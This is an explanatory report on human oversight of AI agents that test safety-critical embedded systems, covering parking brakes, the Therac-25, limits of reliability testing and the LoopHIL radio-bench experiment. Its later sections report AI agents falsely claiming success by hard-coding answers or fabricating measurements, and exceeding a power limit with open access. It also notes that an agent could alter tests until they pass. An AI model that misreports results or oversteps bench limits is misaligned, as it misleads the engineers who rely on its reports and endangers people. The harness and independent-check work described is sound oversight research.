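# Human oversight of AI that tests safety-critical hardware and embedded systems

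## Testing embedded systems and the jobs AI now does in it

An embedded system is a computer built into a device to control it, such as the processor that meters the dose in an infusion pump or the unit that works a car's brakes. It is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Before such a device goes on sale, its makers test the embedded system at length, first in simulation and then on a test bench, a physical set-up of devices, power supplies, actuators and instruments.

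AI systems have begun to take over parts of this work. Most of them build on large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can write code, read logs and interpret screenshots. An AI test agent is such a system with tools and some freedom to choose its own steps. It can plan a test, run it on a bench and report whether the device passed. Human oversight means supervision by people who can understand what the agent is doing, reject its output and stop it.

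Embedded software is harder to verify by reading the code than most other software. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The program runs in a closed loop, reading sensors, acting on the physical world and reading the sensors again, so its correctness depends on timing and safety limits in operation as well as on the source code.

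### The electric parking brake

A car's electric parking brake is a small, complete embedded system. The driver presses a button, an electronic control unit reads it, and motors press the brake pads against the rear discs. Many versions also release the brake when the driver pulls away and clamp harder if the parked car starts to move.

A parking brake can fail dangerously by applying itself while the car is moving, or by losing its function and letting an unattended car roll away. General Motors' *Safety Recall N252532830 Unintended Parking Brake Engagement* (January 2026), a bulletin to dealers, covered certain 2024 and 2025 Chevrolet Blazer EVs in which corroded or damaged wiring could cause either failure. HELLA's *Volvo different models Parking brake slips*, a workshop note from a parts supplier, describes a similar fault, possibly caused by faulty software, in which the brake releases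 by itself after the driver starts the engine and selects a gear.

This complicates the brake's functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly or failing to a safe state. An open brake is the safe state on a motorway but is dangerous on a hill with nobody in the car.

The law covers both cases. UN Regulation No 13-H, whose text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these requirements among others:

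- A failure in the electric transmission must not apply the parking brake unintentionally.
- If the wire between the button and the control unit breaks, the driver must still be able to apply the brake and hold the laden car on an 8% slope. Alternatively, the brake may apply itself once the car is stationary.
- With the ignition off, the driver must be able to apply the brake but not release it, apart from an exception for certain remote-control systems.
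- The brake must hold the laden car on a 20% slope, facing up or down.

That text is the regulation's 01 series of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a later 02 series for brakes that run on stored electrical energy. In a letter interpreting the US federal brake standard, the road-safety regulator NHTSA quotes the requirement that a parking brake stay engaged by "solely mechanical means", so that a flat battery cannot release it.

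How much testing the brake needs depends on its integrity level, which grades the required rigour by the harm a failure could do. Cars use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains how to calculate it. Engineers list the malfunctions, place each one in a driving situation, and rate the result for exposure (E0 to E4, how often the situation occurs), severity (up to S3) and controllability (up to C3, the hardest for those involved to control). They then add the three ratings. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest grade; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is lower or any rating is zero, the event gets no ASIL and ordinary quality management is enough.

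The danger of a fault can depend more on the driving situation than on the fault itself. 42how's *EPB Function Safety Note (20) Conclusion* (2021), a trade blog post, gives the example of a brake caliper that closes by mistake, which may well kill people on a highway but puts nobody at risk below 10 km/h. If engineers rate the highway case E4 for exposure, S3 for severity and C3 for controllability, the ratings sum to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. The low-speed case is rated S0 for severity and needs no ASIL. The controller still has to meet the requirements of its worst case, which is why *Functional Safety ASIL D for Electronic Braking System*, from the supplier Embitel, advertises parking-brake firmware developed to ASIL D.

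Four standards govern most of this work:

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems and grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4.
- ISO 26262 applies to road vehicles. As *Automotive Battery Pack Standards and Design Characteristics* (2025) notes, it is an adaptation of IEC 61508, and it prescribes a way of managing risk rather than any technical solution.
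- DO-178C covers aircraft software, with levels from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety).
- IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical device software, in classes A to C.

Some of them also classify the software tools engineers use by what an unnoticed error in the tool could do to the product.

### The order of tests

Engineers usually test a controller in five stages, and at each one they replace a piece of simulation with the real thing.

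| Stage | What is real | What engineers simulate | A parking-brake fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing yet; the control logic is a model | The car and the controller | The logic allows release with the ignition off |
| Software-in-the-loop | The program code, on an ordinary computer | The car and the control unit | A number overflows in the clamping-force calculation |
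| Processor-in-the-loop | The code on the type of chip the car will use | The car and the rest of the control unit | The calculation takes too long on a small chip |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The complete control unit | The car, through electrical signals | The brake closes at speed when the wheel-speed signal drops out |
| Whole product | The car | Nothing, or only an induced failure | The pads slip on a 20% slope |

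Much of the safety testing happens in the fourth stage. Ministry of Testing's *Agile hardware testing*, an explainer by a practising test engineer, gives the example of a sensor that fails in a car at highway speed, which nobody would want to try on a road. A hardware-in-the-loop simulator can produce that failure every night, but the equipment is expensive and several teams often share one system. Engineers also spend time analysing and debugging each failed run, and much of the appeal of AI is that it could reduce this work.

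Simulation does not replace road testing. *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis in Automotive HiL Validation* (2026) describes the final phase before series production as drives on public roads, complemented by hardware-in-the-loop simulation. Regulation 13-H also requires road tests for approval. In one, the driver applies the parking brake of a laden car at 30 km/h, and the car must decelerate at 1.5 m/s² or more.

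Verification checks whether engineers built a product to its specification, and validation checks whether the product is right for its use. A bench test can verify that a brake closes when the controller receives a valid request, while validation would check whether drivers can tell that it has closed. The electric Fisker Ocean illustrates the difference. According to Carscoops' *NHTSA Closes Fisker Investigation After Rollaway Recall Issued*, if a driver requested the parking brake while the car was moving, the car rejected the request and shifted into neutral. A driver who did not notice could leave it free to roll. Fisker recalled 7,745 cars. If the specification called for that rejection, the car would have passed every verification test despite this hazard.

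A language model that works from written requirements can at best verify a system against them, so if a requirement is wrong, the test will be wrong too.

### AI in the product and AI at the bench

The parking brake contains no AI, and its controller follows fixed rules even if an AI agent writes and runs its tests. In other cases, the AI itself is under test. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a paper from BMW and Amazon Web Services, describes tests that record traces of each step an agent takes, substitute fixed replies for the language model so that a run repeats exactly, and check the outcome with ordinary code.

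AI in a product raises concerns about how the device will behave over years on the road. When AI runs the tests, the concerns are whether the test report can be trusted and whether the bench is safe while the agent operates it. Both sets of concerns apply when an AI agent tests a driver-assistance system, and each needs its own evidence.

### Four jobs for an AI tester

AI can do four jobs in testing. It can draft tests by turning a requirement into steps and expected results. It can operate the test bench, for example by pressing a button, tilting the simulated road or cutting a signal. It can judge results, which makes it the test oracle, the engineers' term for whatever decides if a test passed. An oracle can also be a written expected value, a reference model, an instrument reading or a person. Finally, AI can accept the result for release, the step where a named person normally signs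 off by recording that they accept responsibility.

Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, sort uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by autonomy, impact and how observable the model's output is. The jobs AI does in testing differ clearly in observability. An engineer can read a drafted test before it runs, but a command to a motor takes effect at once. A "pass" verdict is easy to read but doesn't show what the agent overlooked.

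Of the jobs AI now does in testing, drafting has the longest record. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (Augusto, Bertolino and colleagues, 2025) covers 130 articles, only four of them from before 2023, on uses that include writing test code, generating expected results and repairing programs. Commercial tools followed, including one from the German company Vector that drafts unit tests from requirements and leaves them for people to review, according to eeNews Europe's *VectorCAST 2026 adds AI-driven test creation for safety-critical software*.

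Vector's CANoe, a test environment for car electronics, goes further by combining three of the four jobs in one sequence. According to *AI automatisoi auton elektroniikan testauksen*, an article in the Finnish trade publication ETN, a user states a requirement in plain language, and the AI writes the test, runs it, analyses the errors, corrects the test code and runs it again. The user then reviews and approves the results. A test can fail because of a fault in the test or in the product, so an AI that changes the test until it passes could hide a real fault in the product.

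Announcements like these show that a product exists, but not how well it works or who relies on it. The same is true of *Product of the Week* (Oliver, 2026), a sponsored article on BootLoop Test, whose agent generates tests and runs them on real circuit boards.

The evidence is firmer for AI that operates the test bench. *Build or Adopt?* (Khoee, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the truck and bus maker Volvo Group uses in production to test infotainment systems, the screens through which drivers set climate, lights and other functions. The agent takes a screenshot and a list of the elements on the screen, chooses one action, carries it out and checks the screen again. It also decides when it has completed the test. People still review its work, and they rely mainly on the stored screenshots, reasoning and actions to tell a defect in the app from a mistake by the agent. The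 testers interviewed also wanted to check that it had followed the prescribed steps.

Testing an infotainment screen is very different from testing a brake. The evidence on AI testing closer to the machinery is experimental. For example, *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that ran a real radio bench within safety limits fixed in code.

Using AI to judge test results is less mature. In *ARIA*, Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026) had a team of AI agents operate a car maker's infotainment unit and judge the results. The agents reached a verdict in 28 of 30 scenarios and caught all five known defects, but they also reported eight that did not exist, so most of their alarms were false. False alarms take up engineers' time, but a missed defect can end up in cars on the road, and five defects are too few to show how often the agents would miss one.

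Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, is trying language models on a narrower task, explaining why a nightly device test failed. The cause may lie in the product, the test software, the test environment or a combination of these. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes the company's work as a trial, with changes still needed before routine use.

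At the car supplier AUMOVIO, nine developers spent two weeks with an assistant that writes code and checks it against coding rules. They used the checking tool most, including on code they had written themselves. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) let developers start the check directly because, as *Generation and Verification* puts it, "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". This follows the principle of independence, which separates whoever makes a thing from whoever checks it so that one mistake does not affect both the work and the check. The pilot covered only source code, and its simplified rules do not replace the established checking tools that production code needs.

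None of these companies has handed over the fourth job to AI. HCLTech, an IT company, comes closest, but only in a sales pitch. In Asianet Newsable's *HCLTech launches NVIDIA-powered AI solution for virtual vehicle testing*, one of its executives promises to help carmakers "make software release decisions with greater speed and confidence", but HCLTech disclosed no customer deployments. Other companies are at an earlier stage. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) draws on interviews with ten senior engineers and technical experts at four companies that were still exploring whether generative AI was feasible in their development work.

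Unlike drafting, acceptance also has a legal side. The approval form under Regulation 13-H ends with a place, a date and a signature. In the United States, NHTSA does not approve vehicles in advance, and manufacturers themselves must ensure that their cars meet the rules.

### Two hazards

A test can itself injure someone or break equipment. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) lists overheating and excessive rotational speed as conditions in which a test agent should trigger a shutdown. On a parking-brake rig, a caliper could close on a technician's fingers, or a motor held against its stop could burn out. There is almost no such risk in the first three stages, where no machinery moves. The risk grows once a bench has real actuators, and it is greatest when a whole car is tested on a slope.

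The other hazard, present at every stage, is a bad test that lets a dangerous product through. A fault at Volvo Cars, a separate company from Volvo Group, is an example of what testing can miss. NHTSA warned owners of certain hybrid and electric models that their cars could lose all braking while going downhill, and reported one serious incident. According to The Brake Report's *Urgent Brake Failure Warning for Volvo EVs and Hybrids*, a software update meant to repair the rear-view camera caused the defect, which affected an estimated 11,469 vehicles. Someone testing a camera repair has little reason to try the conditions in which the defect appeared, a long downhill coast with no pedal pressed in a regenerative mode, where the electric motor slows the car.

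An AI can let a defective controller pass or endanger people during a test, and it can do either in more than one job. If it drafts a parking-brake test that leaves out the case of a broken wire, a controller that mishandles that fault passes even when the bench runs the test correctly. If it operates the bench and wrongly believes that it has cut the speed signal, the controller passes without being tested for the loss of that signal. If it drafts a test sequence that releases the brake of a car on a ramp, it endangers anyone standing below the car.

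The remedies also differ. A person with a stop button, or an interlock (a mechanism that physically or electrically prevents a dangerous action whatever the software commands), can protect people around the bench. Neither helps against a wrong "pass", because nothing appears to go wrong at the bench.

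## Why the risk of physical harm leads to human approval

The case for having a person accept the results of safety tests runs in four steps:

1. Some failures of a controller injure or kill people, and nobody can undo the harm.
2. Testing cannot show, before the product goes on sale, that such failures are rare enough.
3. Whoever accepts the product therefore has to judge the whole body of evidence, of which the test results are only a part.
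4. A person has to answer for that judgement.

Engineers developed this argument for ordinary software long before AI agents could run test benches. Its best-known example is a radiation therapy machine.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with an electron beam or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. Their account of how AECL developed the software is partly inference because they could not get detailed information about it.

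The older Therac-20 had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of its computer. AECL did not duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software for safety. One programmer wrote the software over several years, building on code from an earlier machine, and apparently left very little documentation. AECL did a "small amount" of software testing on a simulator and otherwise tested the machine as a whole. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justification.

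In March 1986 the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, entered the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for electrons. One part of the program had already read the settings and kept those for X-rays, while another part moved the machine's turntable to the position for electrons. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When the operator switched it on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one requested. Such stops were common and until then had caused only inconvenience, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The video and audio links to the treatment room were not working, so the operator could not tell that the patient was in pain and trying to get up. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered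 in less than a second. The patient died five months after the accident.

Warnings had begun the previous summer. In June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was not possible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, the company's engineers said it could not. Seven weeks later, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose. AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch arrangement and claimed that this improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, then saw strange burns on a patient. Its staff did not believe the machine had caused them, partly because of that figure, and AECL sent them two pages of technical reasons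 why it could not have.

After the accident in March, AECL's staff told the Tyler clinic that they knew of no other overdoses. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April, and on 11 April the machine gave a second patient a fatal dose. Another patient, in Yakima, died after an overdose in January 1987, according to *Software Can Kill*, a University of Washington teaching page that quotes a book by Leveson.

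The Therac-20 had the same software error, but there it only blew fuses and tripped breakers because separate hardware circuits kept the beam from starting. The final repair of the Therac-25 included a new hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is at an unsafe level.

A company can release a shopping app with gaps in its testing, wait for complaints and repair whatever fails. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine was handled this way, its faults were discovered through injuries to patients. Products that can cause irreversible harm need evidence from testing before the first customer uses them, because a later correction does not help anyone already hurt. This argument weakens as the potential harm gets smaller, and it hardly applies to a brake caliper that closes when the vehicle is moving at walking pace.

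### How little a clean test record shows

Suppose a controller runs for n hours on a test bench without a dangerous failure. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which drops below 5% once λn exceeds −ln 0.05, or about 3. The clean record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 3/n per hour. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule to surgeons, for whom a complication that has never happened in n operations may still have a risk as high as 3/n.

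Even if the Therac-25 had run for all 2,700 hours without a dangerous failure, that would show only that such failures happened less often than about once in 900 hours. Safety-critical systems have to meet far stricter requirements.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit | Time on 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
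| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

These rates are so small because so many products are in use. If a million people each drive for an hour a day, a brake fault with a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour will occur more than 30 times a year. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes a similar calculation for aircraft. The usual requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

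In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would wait to see a single failure. For a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait with ten copies on test is about 114,000 years. They chose ten because fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that projects can rarely afford to test more.

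Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which updates an observer's prior belief with evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 failure-free hours should give even odds that the system will last another 1,000. An observer who concludes from the same test that the system will probably run for a million hours must essentially have believed that beforehand.

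All these figures assume that the test resembles real use, and the Therac-25 accidents show that this is a strong assumption. The fault in Tyler appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator does. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until the hospital's physicist explained that the editing had to be fast. Leveson and Turner quote a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official who noted that the machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without accident.

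### Ways around the arithmetic

Engineers have looked for ways to claim more reliability from less testing, such as counting the improvement as testers find and repair faults. But common faults surface early and rare ones stay hidden. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also add a new fault, as when Volvo Cars' update for a rear-view camera introduced one in the brakes, so the failure-free hours from before a repair no longer count in full.

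Another way is redundancy, in which several teams write separate programs for the same task and the programs vote. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that run once a second, each wrong once in a million runs. The voted system fails about 10⁻⁸ times per hour if the errors are independent, but could fail as often as 10⁻² times per hour if they coincide. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and far more errors coincided than independence would predict. The same doubt applies to using one AI model to check another. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a finding that the errors of more than 350 language models were substantially correlated.

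An AI agent can run a bench all night and still come nowhere near 30 million hours on real hardware. Simulation is more promising because it can run far faster than the real machine. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The result then depends on the reliability of the simulator and the test oracle. If the oracle detects only a fraction d of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). The AI judges in the infotainment trial by Azevedo, Lima and Faria caught all five known defects, but that result is still compatible with a true detection rate of 55%, which would raise the bound to about 5.5/n.

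Testing can support modest reliability targets. A safety system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, needs about 30,000 representative trials without a failure to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini likewise object to readers who attribute a fixed numerical limit to them. How much testing can show depends on the system and on the money available. The claim that testing falls short therefore applies to complex software with very strict targets, a category that tends to include brakes and flight controls.

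### From missing proof to a judgement

When statistics cannot show that software is reliable enough, Littlewood and Strigini see two options. One is to design the system to rely less on the software. When they wrote, British guidance for nuclear plants did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed designers towards separate and redundant protection. The Therac-20's hardware circuits also provided protection separate from the software.

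The other option is to decide that a system is good enough "on different grounds". Civil aviation took this route. Its software standard sets requirements for development and verification instead of relying on estimates of the probability of remaining errors, because no estimation method was thought to deserve enough confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that DO-178C, the current edition, keeps that position.

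Those other grounds include the design, the development process, the interlocks and the record of similar products. Each helps, but less than one might hope. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, an observer with no earlier opinion should still allow a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh will fall short, under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for the probability of another success, (n+1)/(n+2). A carmaker that has released ten products with AI-written tests and seen no accident is at best in that position.

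No accepted formula combines a clean test record, a good process and a sound interlock into one verdict, so someone has to weigh them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, think expert judgement will inevitably keep an important role for this reason, even though they aim to make such judgements more formal.

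Specialists disagree about whether this judgement should rest on probabilities. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, rejects them for software. In every software-related accident that Leveson had investigated or read about over 30 years, a risk calculation had earlier persuaded decision-makers that the accident could not happen. Leveson prefers the rule of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence. The navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and it lost none of those in the programme over the next 54 years, although that record does not show how much this one rule contributed. Littlewood and Strigini reply that uncertainty remains whether or not people calculate it, and that a calculation is useful precisely when it shows how little ground for confidence there is. On either view, a test report alone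 is not enough to decide whether to release the product.

The argument so far supports requiring judgement, which an AI could in principle exercise. Doubts about the AI's reliability would not settle whether a person should approve instead. A thousand approvals without a dangerous mistake would only show that an AI makes such mistakes in fewer than 0.3% of approvals, but few human approvers could show a better record. The reason to require a person is answerability. Other people can question an engineer who accepts a product, and that engineer can refuse, explain the decision and suffer consequences for it.

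Users of the Therac-25 had no one to question about whether its software was safe. At a meeting in 1987, they asked for an independent evaluation of the software. AECL's representative said that two outside experts had reviewed it but could not name them. The representative also said that the company had tested its latest changes but had not documented the tests. In a lawsuit, none of the AECL employees who gave evidence could describe the programmer's education or experience.

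### Responsible, approve, watch

Calls to keep a human in the loop often combine several demands. For example, *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable* (Brown, 2026) describes one model in which a person makes the decision and is accountable for it, and another in which the AI decides while a person watches and can override it. It then declares both to be immutable requirements for safety-critical fields. This position makes three separate claims, which need different support.

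| Claim | On the parking-brake project | Harm it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A person must be responsible | A named engineer answers for the release, including the tests an AI wrote | Gaps in the evidence that nobody owns |
| A person must approve | The engineer examines the evidence and can refuse the release | A wrong "pass" that leaves some trace in the evidence |
| A person must watch | A technician stands by the rig with a stop button | An injury at the bench that develops slowly |

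The argument from irreversible harm most strongly supports the claim that a person must be responsible, and it does not require anyone to check every step. A carmaker is responsible for welds its robots made, and engineers already rely on some tools without checking each output. But the responsible person must have been able to find out what was wrong and act on it. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler had a display that showed an underdose and had no view of the patient. Leveson and Turner conclude that a company cannot leave such checks to operators without giving them a means of detecting errors. An engineer who signs for an AI agent's verdicts without access to the recorded signals is in a similar position to that operator.

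The argument for human approval requires only that reviewers sometimes notice problems that tests miss, not that they be better than machines. People do err. In the Therac-25 accidents, patients reported their burns correctly, and technicians, doctors and engineers explained them away. But when AECL submitted test data to show that it had repaired the machine's editing fault, an FDA reviewer noticed that the figures "prove the exact opposite result". AECL then found that a technician had filled in the form wrongly, and promised to repeat the test. The reviewer worked for a different organisation and had seen the data as well as the verdict. How often reviewers miss an AI's mistakes is a separate empirical question, which this one case cannot answer.

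A harder objection is that a signature can take the place of an actual check. Tan writes that recorded acceptance gives work authority but does not make it correct, and that human review of every AI contribution is "not a complete organizing principle". Tan instead proposes choosing how to accept each piece of work. In a trial on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, Tan divided the work into 17 units. An AI-written program that generated the part's geometry passed 23 automatic checks, so the workflow accepted it. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but there was not enough evidence that the calculation had converged, so the workflow referred those results to an engineer. This was one demonstration, run by the method's own author, who makes no claim about the wing's safety. It suggests that human approval is most useful at release and wherever the evidence leaves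 a question open. The argument gives little support to requiring a person to approve each drafted test, especially if a reliable automatic check exists.

Having a person watch a test may not prevent harm, because some harms are over before anyone can react. The Therac-25 delivered its overdoses in less than a second, and even its automatic shut-off took 0.3 seconds, which was too long. Watching also fails when the instruments are wrong. In Hamilton, the display read "no dose" after each attempt, and the operator restarted the treatment four times. People also lose attention. Brown recounts that in 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a video on a phone. Leveson thinks relying on operators to detect errors and recover in time "isn't realistic", particularly without proper support.

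Watching a test helps when harm builds up slowly and the watcher has a reliable instrument and the authority to stop the test. A technician can see a brake motor's temperature climb over several minutes, or a car begin to creep down a ramp. But a caliper closes too quickly for anyone to react, so protecting a technician's fingers takes an interlock that cuts the motor's power whenever the guard is open. Before the run, a person checks that the interlock works and decides whether to approve the sequence.

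## AI agents operating real test benches

In October 2026, Shah and colleagues at the National University of Singapore reported an experiment in which they connected six AI models to a real radio bench in a laboratory. Each model worked on the bench with open access through a plain command line, and again under restrictions through LoopHIL, a harness, or layer of software between the agent and the devices.

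### The LoopHIL experiment

The bench had two software-defined radios, one to transmit and one to listen. A program sets the frequency, power and signal format of such a radio. The agents had four tasks. The easiest was to transmit a plain carrier wave at a stated power, and the next was to send data packets and decode 100 of them. Another used backscatter, in which a small tag with no transmitter of its own switches its antenna to reflect another radio's carrier in a pattern. The hardest was to get a commercial receiver chip to accept 500 backscatter packets.

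Like a brake system, a radio link depends on several devices working together. If a timer on the tag is off by half a percent, the program still compiles and runs without an error message, but the receiver rejects the packets and no single device shows the fault. Engineers normally find such faults with instruments.

With open access, each model ran in its vendor's own coding agent, with file tools, a command line and the equipment attached. With the harness, the model could access the bench only through tools that accept a fixed set of commands. It could still write analysis scripts, but these ran in a sandbox with no access to the USB ports, serial lines or network. The harness also included short notes written by experts.

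The agent had to write a specification for its link, which the harness locked before testing so that the agent could not lower the target later. The harness then took its own measurements rather than relying on the agent's account of its work. It measured in a fixed order, stopped at the first failure and named the device at fault. After each run, with or without the harness, a separate check decoded the recorded signal again with its own software and confirmed that the radio had recorded it.

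Each model tried each task once in each condition, which makes 48 runs.

| Task | Completed with open access | Completed through the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit a carrier wave | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Send and decode packets | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Send packets by backscatter | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Send backscatter packets to a commercial receiver | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| All tasks | 13 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

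In all six cases where the results differed, the model completed the task with the harness and failed it without. If the harness made no difference, all six would point the same way only about 3% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the harness helped, although four of the six cases came from the hardest task, where its tools spared the agents from configuring the commercial receiver from scratch. Shah and colleagues evaluated the harness only as a whole, so their figures cannot separate the effect of the restricted tools from that of the measurements or the expert notes.

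Some agents reported success they had not achieved. Shah and colleagues call a claim unsupported when the reported numbers meet every threshold but the separate check finds that the hardware does not back them up. There were seven such claims with open access and four with the harness, all from the two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. With open access, these two models failed seven of their eight runs and claimed success in all seven. In some runs the agent wrote the expected answer into the program. In others it reported a value that no measurement could produce, or generated the "measurement" in software. Anyone using such a report as safety evidence has to compare it with recordings that the agent could not have written.

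The four larger models completed 12 of 16 runs with open access and all 16 with the harness, and made no unsupported claims in either condition. That is encouraging, but a behavior that occurs in one of every twenty runs could easily not appear in 16.

### Power limits and competing goals

The carrier task specified a transmit power of 1 milliwatt. With open access, agents transmitted at up to roughly 80 times that power (about 19 decibels more). In every harness run, the radio transmitted at the requested power.

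Both groups of agents had the same instruction, so the difference came from where the limit was enforced. A software-defined radio usually takes a gain setting rather than a power in milliwatts, and an agent that does not measure the radio's output can easily miss the target power by a large factor. Before a command reached a device, the harness calculated the power, the frequency and the share of time spent transmitting. It rejected any command with a value outside the limits and returned an error to the agent.

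Eighty milliwatts of radio power would not hurt anyone in the room, though it could interfere with other people's equipment. Mistakes with a brake motor can do more damage, because an agent that misjudges the current by a factor of two could burn out the motor.

Limits in code can fail when they rely on wrong information. The harness calculated the tag's emissions from the settings that the tag's software declared, so a program that declared the wrong settings could have passed the check. Limits in code also work only if the agent has no other route to the device, so keeping USB access out of the sandbox matters as much as the limits do.

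Shah and colleagues then repeated the hardest task, but also required the agent to reduce the tag's power consumption once the link worked. Completion with the harness fell from five of six runs to one of six. With open access it rose from one to two, which is too small a change to interpret.

The energy goal caused two problems. The extra steps took time from the same budget, and each attempt to save power could shift the tag's timing. The commercial receiver tolerates much less timing error than the harness's own checks, so a change could pass those checks and still leave the receiver with no output. This happened in one run after the agent changed how the tag built its packets, and the agent reversed the change. Five of the six runs that measured the tag's power reduced it, by 19% to 96%. But three other runs reported power figures they never measured, and another reported a saving although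 the tag's power consumption had risen.

A company might casually give a brake-testing agent a second goal by asking it to finish the night's tests sooner. The agent could then shorten the motor's cooling pauses or skip slow test cases.

More instruments did not help every agent. When Shah and colleagues added a logic analyser, which records the voltage on a pin over time, completion of the simpler backscatter task rose from four of six to five of six with the harness but fell from three to two without the harness. Only two of the open-access agents recorded anything with the analyser. One open-access agent saw that the tag's processor was not running and blamed the wiring.

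### What the larger benchmarks add

LoopHIL tested each model once on each task. Other studies from 2026 have more runs, but they measure how well AI writes and debugs embedded software, which is only part of running a test bench.

García-Carrasco and colleagues simulated both the controller and the machine it controls. In *EmbedGym*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) also used simulated boards, but repeated a sample of the results on real ones. In *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) loaded every program onto a real board while a person watched what it did, which took about 100 hours. In *Embedded Arena*, Zhang, Le Metzger and colleagues (2026) let agents load programs onto real boards repeatedly and gave them current and temperature measurements after each attempt.

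| Study | Hardware | AI models | Scale | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Real radio bench | 6 | 4 tasks, 48 runs | A separate check of the recordings |
| García-Carrasco and colleagues | Simulated | 7 | 5 tasks, 420 runs | Hidden tests |
| Zhao and colleagues | Simulated, with 60 programs repeated on real boards | 8 | 598 tasks, 14,352 runs | Hidden tests with exact timing |
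| Li and colleagues | Three real boards | 1 | 42 tasks, 378 combinations of task, board and notes | A person at the board |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three real boards with instruments | 6 | 3 kinds of task, up to 10 attempts per run | Instruments and an AI judge |

Code that compiles often fails on the device. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, agents that received only compiler messages produced code that compiled 99.7% of the time, but a fifth of that code behaved incorrectly. Li and colleagues found a similar gap on real boards. Without expert notes, 115 of 126 first attempts compiled, but 28 of those ran incorrectly.

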